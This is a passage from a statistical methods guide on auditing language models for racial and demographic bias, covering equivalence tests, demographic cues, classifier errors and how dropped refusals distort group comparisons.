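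| Outcome | Estimate (95% interval) | Minimum detectable effect | Margin | Largest gap not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | +0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Rating, lending | +0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | 0.042 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| Rating, triage | +0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | 0.026 | 0.090 | 0.018 |
| Ranking, hiring | +0.008 (−0.044 to 0.060) | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.052 |
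| Ranking, lending | not given in places | 0.132 | 0.067 | at least 0.077 |
| Ranking, triage | not given in places | 0.232 | 0.067 | at least 0.137 |

In all three areas, the ratings rule out an advantage of 0.090 points for Black applicants, but they don't show that there is no advantage. The p-value for the advantage in lending is about 0.002, slightly above the 0.0014 threshold that the correction set for the smallest p-value. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that the results fit a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants.

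The margin is also set as if Lukk's estimate of 0.090 were exact, but the confidence interval for that estimate starts at 0.05. The hiring estimate is 0.043 points lower than Lukk's, but the difference has a p-value of about 0.19, so the two studies may have measured the same effect.

In the hiring rankings, the first 150 sets could rule out only gaps above 0.174 places, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 more. Deciding to collect more data after seeing an estimate can bias a test, but the new sets pass the test when analyzed alone, ruling out gaps above about 0.055 places.

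The bigger limitation is that this bound applies to Black applicants, whereas Lukk found the 0.067-place penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black ones. Vohra and Ravikiran report no such bound for Asian applicants in hiring, so those applicants could still face the penalty Lukk found.

For lending and triage, they state that they neither detected nor ruled out a penalty of the published size. The standard errors are so large that even an estimate of exactly zero would have failed the equivalence test.

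The yes-or-no decisions give the most precise result. The gap in shortlisting was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. Any gap in that range is far smaller than the 2.12 points that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. However, the result may not hold for other résumés, because it comes from only 12 profiles.

### Planted gaps as a positive control

A laboratory checks a test by running it on a sample known to be positive. Auditors can do the same by adding an artificial gap to the data and checking whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four gaps, in standard deviations, in the triage rankings:

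| Planted gap | Recovered gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The estimates are close to the sizes of the planted gaps, but only the two larger gaps are distinguishable from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty is about 0.06 standard deviations on this scale, so the control shows that the analysis can detect large gaps, but not that it would have detected the disputed one. The control also tests only the analysis, because a planted gap appears in the data whether or not the models noticed the names.

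Rerunning Lukk's appeals on the same five models tests the whole procedure. The Asian ranking penalty was 0.064 places, almost exactly the published value, and the Black rating advantage was 0.193 points. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the rerun agrees with the published results only in direction.

### List position and the paper's title

Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in the mixed sets (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference of 0.045 runs from −0.167 to 0.057, and Vohra and Ravikiran describe the position effect as "comparable or larger", not reliably larger. The interval extends much further below 0.045 than above it because each resample uses the largest of twelve demographic estimates, which chance tends to inflate.

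The paper's subtitle claim that instrument effects "rival" demographic bias is therefore fair, though partly because the demographic effects are so small. The abstract's conclusion that verdicts reflect the audit's construction "more than demographic bias" goes too far. List position also couldn't have changed the verdict on race here, because each race appeared equally often in each position. Position would matter if an employer's software sorted applicants by surname and one group's names tended to come first.

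The main title, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describes the disagreement between earlier audits better than it describes this audit's results. Here, ratings, decisions and rankings all showed no significant gap. Rewording the instructions also made no detectable difference once the comparison used the same applications for each group.

### Forced rankings and other cues

Lukk required a strict order, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and suggest that forcing an order may have caused part of the reversal. That seems unlikely to be the main cause. In the sets with different stories, Lukk's models tried to give ties in only 0.06 percent of cases when race varied. Yet Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated Lukk's data and found an Asian penalty of 0.075 places in the disguised sets and 0.050 in the transparent ones. A forced-ranking version of the hiring audit would settle the question.

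These name-based audits also do not show whether dialect, photographs or explicit statements of identity would produce gaps that names do not. They did not measure how strongly each model associates the names with race. If that association is weak, an audit could produce a narrow interval around zero even if the model would treat people differently when their race was clear.

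## Gaps produced by the cue, the scoring or dropped responses

A gap can have a narrow confidence interval and still not measure how the model treats a group. The cue may fail to convey the group, or may also convey something else. The classifier that scores the responses may make more mistakes for one group than for another, and dropping refusals may leave the groups with different sets of prompts. A larger sample would not fix any of these problems, just as it would not remove the list-position effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured.

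### Four cues for the same race

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues took 501 questions about health, salaries and the law and varied the wording, jobs and cities in them. They signaled the user's race in four ways. A line of "memory" before the question gave a name or an explicit label, such as "Black male". Other prompts began with an earlier conversation by a Black or White user, or put the question into African American English. This produced 14.8 million prompts for Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

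For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much adding a cue shifted the model's answer. These shifts correlated at about 0.98 between the Black and White versions of the same cue, but at only about 0.66 between two different kinds of cue for the same race.

The 0.98 correlation is less striking than it looks because Black and White names are placed in the same memory line, so any effect of the line itself is common to both. A correlation is also not affected by a constant gap. If every salary recommendation were exactly $2,000 lower for Black users than for White users, the correlation would be 1. The two figures show that cues are not interchangeable, but they don't measure the size of the racial gaps.

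The ratios of average outcomes for Black and White users show this more directly. A ratio above 1 means that Black users received higher salaries, or more "yes" answers, on average.

| Task and model | Lowest and highest Black/White ratio across cues |
|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5.2 | 0.993 to 1.077 |
| Law, GPT-5.2 | 0.959 to 1.024 |
| Law, Llama-3.1 | 0.950 to 1.000 |
| Salary, OLMo2 | 0.920 to 1.006 |

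Tonneau and colleagues found eight reversals of direction across nine combinations of task and model. They counted a reversal only when two cues had ratios on opposite sides of 1 and intervals that did not overlap, which is stronger evidence than a difference in sign alone. Some reversals are still trivial in size, such as the one in Llama's legal advice, which depends on a ratio that rounds to 1.000.

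They also estimate that a single-cue audit would disagree with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32.4 percent of the time. That majority gives extra weight to names, because it counts three lists of names separately even though they produce almost identical shifts.

No one kind of cue always produces the larger gap. Gemma's refusals differed more by stated race than by dialect. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, also found more bias when a prompt named someone as a dialect speaker than when it contained dialect text. However, they note that earlier work on explicit mentions of demographic groups had found the opposite.

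### Does the model recognize the group?

Tonneau and colleagues tested how strongly each cue suggests race by asking each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which the model guessed "Black".

| Cue | Llama-3.1 | OLMo2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| African American English | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
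| Names, lowest and highest of three lists | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| Earlier conversation, two sources | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Suppose a model identifies 10 percent of Black users as Black from their names, and answers "yes" to those users 10 percentage points less often. The audit would measure a gap of only 1 point. Dividing 1 by 0.10 recovers the 10-point gap, provided that names affect the answers only through the race the model infers.

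OLMo2's results show why that assumption is risky. The model never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect produced ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 in the three tasks. Either the wording changed the answers without any inference about race, or the model's guesses don't reliably indicate what influences its advice. A recognition test is still useful because it can reveal that a null result comes from a cue too weak to reveal an effect.

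### Adding cue type to the regression

An auditor with several cues can let the gap differ between them. With names as the reference and explicit labels as the second cue, the regression is

y = prompt's own intercept + b₁ × Black + b₂ × Label + b₃ × (Black × Label) + error

The gap is b₁ for names and b₁ + b₃ for labels, so testing whether b₃ is zero tests whether the two gaps differ. Each further cue normally adds two columns. Dialect adds only one, because the audit has no White dialect, so "Dialect" and "Black × Dialect" would be the same column. The dialect coefficient combines the effect of race with the effects of everything else the rewording changes.

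Tonneau and colleagues defend using standard English as the White counterpart by noting that Llama and OLMo2 predict "White" for nearly every prompt without a cue. GPT-5.2 predicts "Unknown", so this argument doesn't apply to it. Even for Llama and OLMo2, the argument doesn't separate the effect of race from the effect of wording.

A regression that leaves out the interaction between group and cue estimates an average gap across cues, with weights that depend on the study's design. Of the 4,551,000 health prompts, names account for 58.5 percent, earlier conversations for 39.0, labels for 2.2 and dialect for 0.1. If the gaps were +1 point for names, 0 for conversations, −6 for labels and +5 for dialect, the average would be zero with equal weights and about +0.5 when weighted by number of prompts.

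Either average would describe real users only if its weights matched how often people reveal their identity through each cue. Without data on that, it is better to report every cue separately, along with the range, as Tonneau and colleagues advise.

The wording within a cue also affects a model's output. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studied consumer complaints that two language models had rewritten in the voices of different personas. Persona effects common to both rewriting models explained 1.6 percent of the variation in one decision model's output for the same complaint. Most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting, the particular paraphrase, the order of the answer options and noise.

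Personas can explain a small share of the variation and still differ noticeably. If two equally common personas explained 1.6 percent of the variation, their averages would differ by 2 × √0.016 ≈ 0.25 standard deviations. An audit with one wording per dialect, such as Haq and Saldías's, can't separate the dialect's effect from the wording's. Using several independently written versions for each dialect, and treating version as a random effect, would make the confidence interval reflect the uncertainty from the choice of wording.

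### A gap made by the classifier

Suppose a model writes hostile responses to 10 percent of users in each of two groups, A and B. The auditor's classifier detects 90 percent of the hostile responses in both. It also flags some harmless ones, 5 percent for group A and 15 percent for group B, perhaps because the model answers group B in a dialect that the classifier handles badly. The measured rates are

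A: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

B: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22.5%

The audit reports a 9-point gap where none exists. With 2,000 independent responses per group, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the false gap is highly statistically significant.

If the classifier had the same error rates for both groups, its mistakes would shrink a real gap but could not create one. The measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. With a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.5.

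A language model can classify hate speech accurately overall and still make more errors for one group than for others. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models on 421 sentence templates, each completed with seven groups. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements) above 95 percent, but two missed hateful statements about women 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. The models' explanations for such misses often described the statement as personal dislike. Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

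If 20 percent of the responses about every group in an audit were hostile, a miss rate 8.3 percentage points higher for women would make the model look 1.7 points less hostile toward them (0.20 × 8.3).

Wang and Song also found that apparent differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared when they compared identical templates. The differences had come from reclaimed slurs, which the test set contained only for some groups. An auditor checking a classifier should therefore compare its errors on matched texts, or the check will be unbalanced in the same way as a badly designed audit.

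*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether language models predict human raters' labels less accurately for some demographic groups than for others. On two data sets, the error did not differ by group. On a third, it was 38 percent for Black raters and 23 to 30 percent for the other ethnic groups.

In Haq and Saldías's audit, the text has the same subject for every user, which removes one source of unequal error. But Gemma ended one answer to the stated Black user with "Good luck with your sales work." If the regard classifier gives such closing remarks a lower negative score, they could account for part of the small regard gap between users, rather than the sentence about the topic.

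### Correcting the scores with human labels

If the error rates are known, the auditor can solve for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For group A this is (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10 percent, and for group B it is (0.225 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 10 percent. The calculation needs separate error rates for each group, because using the average false-positive rate of 10 percent for both would increase the false gap from 9 points to 11.

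Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. People score a random sample of responses from each group, and the average difference between their scores and the classifier's corrects the overall result:

corrected average = classifier's average over all responses + average of (human score − classifier score) in the labeled sample

In the example, the average difference is −3.5 points for group A and −12.5 for group B, so both corrected rates are 10 percent. The table shows the expected results for 2,000 responses per group, with 200 of them labeled by people. The standard errors assume independent responses.

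| Method | Expected gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9.0 points | 1.2 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.0 |
| Classifier with correction | 0 | 3.0 |
| Classifier with correction and the best weight | 0 | 2.4 |

The plain correction removes the false gap but is no more precise than the human labels alone, because this classifier is too inaccurate. The last row multiplies the classifier's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, which the auditor estimates from the labeled sample, so that a poor classifier has less effect on the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this weighted approach with the formula based on error rates and derives conditions under which the weighted approach has the smaller variance.

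Many researchers check that a model judge agrees well with people, then run ordinary tests on its scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated judges with different amounts of bias and noise when no true difference existed. On rating scales, false positives were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no scores, the false-positive rate was about 37 percent even when kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) was 0.81.

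A judge with little random noise can agree closely with people and still slightly favor one condition, and the low noise makes that preference easier to detect. The 37 percent comes from simulations with a built-in bias, so it is not a forecast for a typical judge. The rate stayed near 5 percent without bias, as it did with the corrected tests.

Arawjo also gives an example with 860 real essays on four topics. The averaged scores of six model judges differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), although the judges' agreement with human raters was "substantial". The p-value was 0.31 after correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, and 0.47 when calculated from the human scores for all the essays.

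For an audit, human raters should score every version of each sampled prompt so that the correction keeps the pairing. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition. That may be enough for a valid test, but in the example above, even 200 labels per group leave a standard error of more than 2 points.

The raters should not know which cue produced a response, though dialect in the text may reveal it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in human labels carry over into the calibration of the judge. If the raters are harsher on one group's responses, the corrected gap will include that harshness.

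### The refusal check in the running example

Two people read 504 responses to check the list of phrases that Haq and Saldías used to find refusals. All 168 responses that the list flagged were refusals by the study's definition, for a precision of 1.00. Among the other 336, one reviewer found three missed refusals and the other found two, for an average recall of 0.985.

That recall was measured on a sample in which refusals were far more common than in the full data. Only 168 of the sample's unflagged responses came from Gemma. If the missed refusals were all Gemma's, an average of 2.5 in 168 would imply about 170 among its 11,463 unflagged responses in the full data. Recall there would then be about 1,743 / 1,913, or 91 percent. This estimate is rough because it rests on two or three cases.

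More importantly, Haq and Saldías balanced the sample by model, topic and predicted refusal, but not by race or cue, so they did not test whether the list missed more refusals in some conditions than in others. If the missed refusals were spread evenly, the 8.3-point gap between the stated Black and White identities would stay the same. If all 170 missed refusals belonged to the stated White identity, the gap would fall to about half a point. That is very unlikely, but checking an equal number of responses from each condition would show whether the list missed more refusals for one identity than the other.

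Small errors in a refusal filter can affect one group almost exclusively. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about people with mental health conditions, described as either American or North Korean. On prompts about what action to take, Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The filter had at first missed 20 of these refusals, which contained "I can't" with a curly apostrophe. All 20 were about North Koreans, and without them the ratio was 1.15.

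### Why dropping refusals breaks the match

The similarity and regard regressions exclude Gemma's 1,743 refusals, which removes 28.9 percent of its responses to the stated Black identity but only 0.8 percent of its responses to Singlish. Haq and Saldías acknowledge the resulting "survivorship bias".

An invented example shows how this can create a gap. A model receives 100 mild prompts and 100 controversial ones from each group. Its answers always score 0.1 for hostility on mild prompts and 0.4 on controversial ones, whoever asks. It answers every mild prompt, but only 80 of the controversial ones for White users and 40 for Black users. The average scores of the remaining answers are

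White: (100 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.4) / 180 = 0.23

Black: (100 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.4) / 140 = 0.19

The model seems friendlier to Black users because it refuses them more often. Prompt intercepts, which Haq and Saldías used, solve this version of the problem by comparing answers to the same prompt. They don't help if the model refuses Black users when its answer would have been hostile, because the missing answers then differ from the remaining ones even for the same prompt.

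Refusal rates often vary by group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found that historically marginalized groups often had higher refusal rates, while American, Canadian and French groups had some of the lowest.

Scoring refusals as ordinary text doesn't solve the problem either. When Kashif and colleagues did this, three of their seven measures made North Koreans look less mistreated, because those measures rarely rated a polite refusal as biased. Three others flagged either most responses or none, so they barely distinguished the two nationalities. The last, a word list, showed a larger disparity, but only because it contained "can", which matched "I can't".

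### What an auditor can do about missing scores

The simplest remedy is to keep only prompts that the model answered in every condition. For Gemma, that means dropping the 706 fragments with mixed results and at most 18 others, so at least 1,477 of the 2,201 would remain. This makes the comparison matched again but limits it to the fragments that were easiest for Gemma to complete. Haq and Saldías also have a complete data set for Qwen, which never refused. Similarity and regard estimates for Qwen alone would show whether their findings hold without any selection.

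Another option is to consider what the missing scores could have been. Across both models, 14.5 percent of responses to the stated Black identity have no regard score, compared with 10.3 percent for the stated White identity. If the missing scores could take any value in the classifier's range of 0 to 1, the possible gaps would span 0.145 + 0.103, or about 0.25, which is far too wide to be informative when the estimate is −0.005.

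A more useful calculation finds how unusual the missing answers would have to be to change the conclusion. If they had scored higher than the remaining answers by the same amount for both identities, an increase of about 0.12, or half a standard deviation, would bring the gap to zero:

0.005 / (0.145 − 0.103) = 0.12

If the missing answers had been more negative only for the stated Black identity, a difference of 0.005 / 0.145 = 0.035 would be enough to erase the regard gap. Both figures are approximate because they ignore the fragment intercepts, but even the sign of this gap seems uncertain.

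An auditor can also model refusals and scores as two outcomes. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers. They also suggest a third category for answers that begin with a disclaimer. In their data, these answers were more common for Americans, although refusals were more common for North Koreans.

A joint regression of refusals and scores can let their prompt intercepts be correlated. This accounts for prompts that tend to produce both refusals and hostile answers, but not for refusals that depend on what the missing answer would have said. A model meant to correct for this dependence needs either a factor that affects refusals but not scores, or strong assumptions about the distribution of the missing scores.

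An auditor who mainly wants to know whether users get an acceptable answer can avoid missing scores by recording 1 for a completed answer without hostility and 0 for anything else. Every prompt then has a value in every condition, so the ordinary matched comparison works again. This combined outcome treats a refusal and an insult as equally bad, so the auditor should also report the refusal and hostility rates separately.
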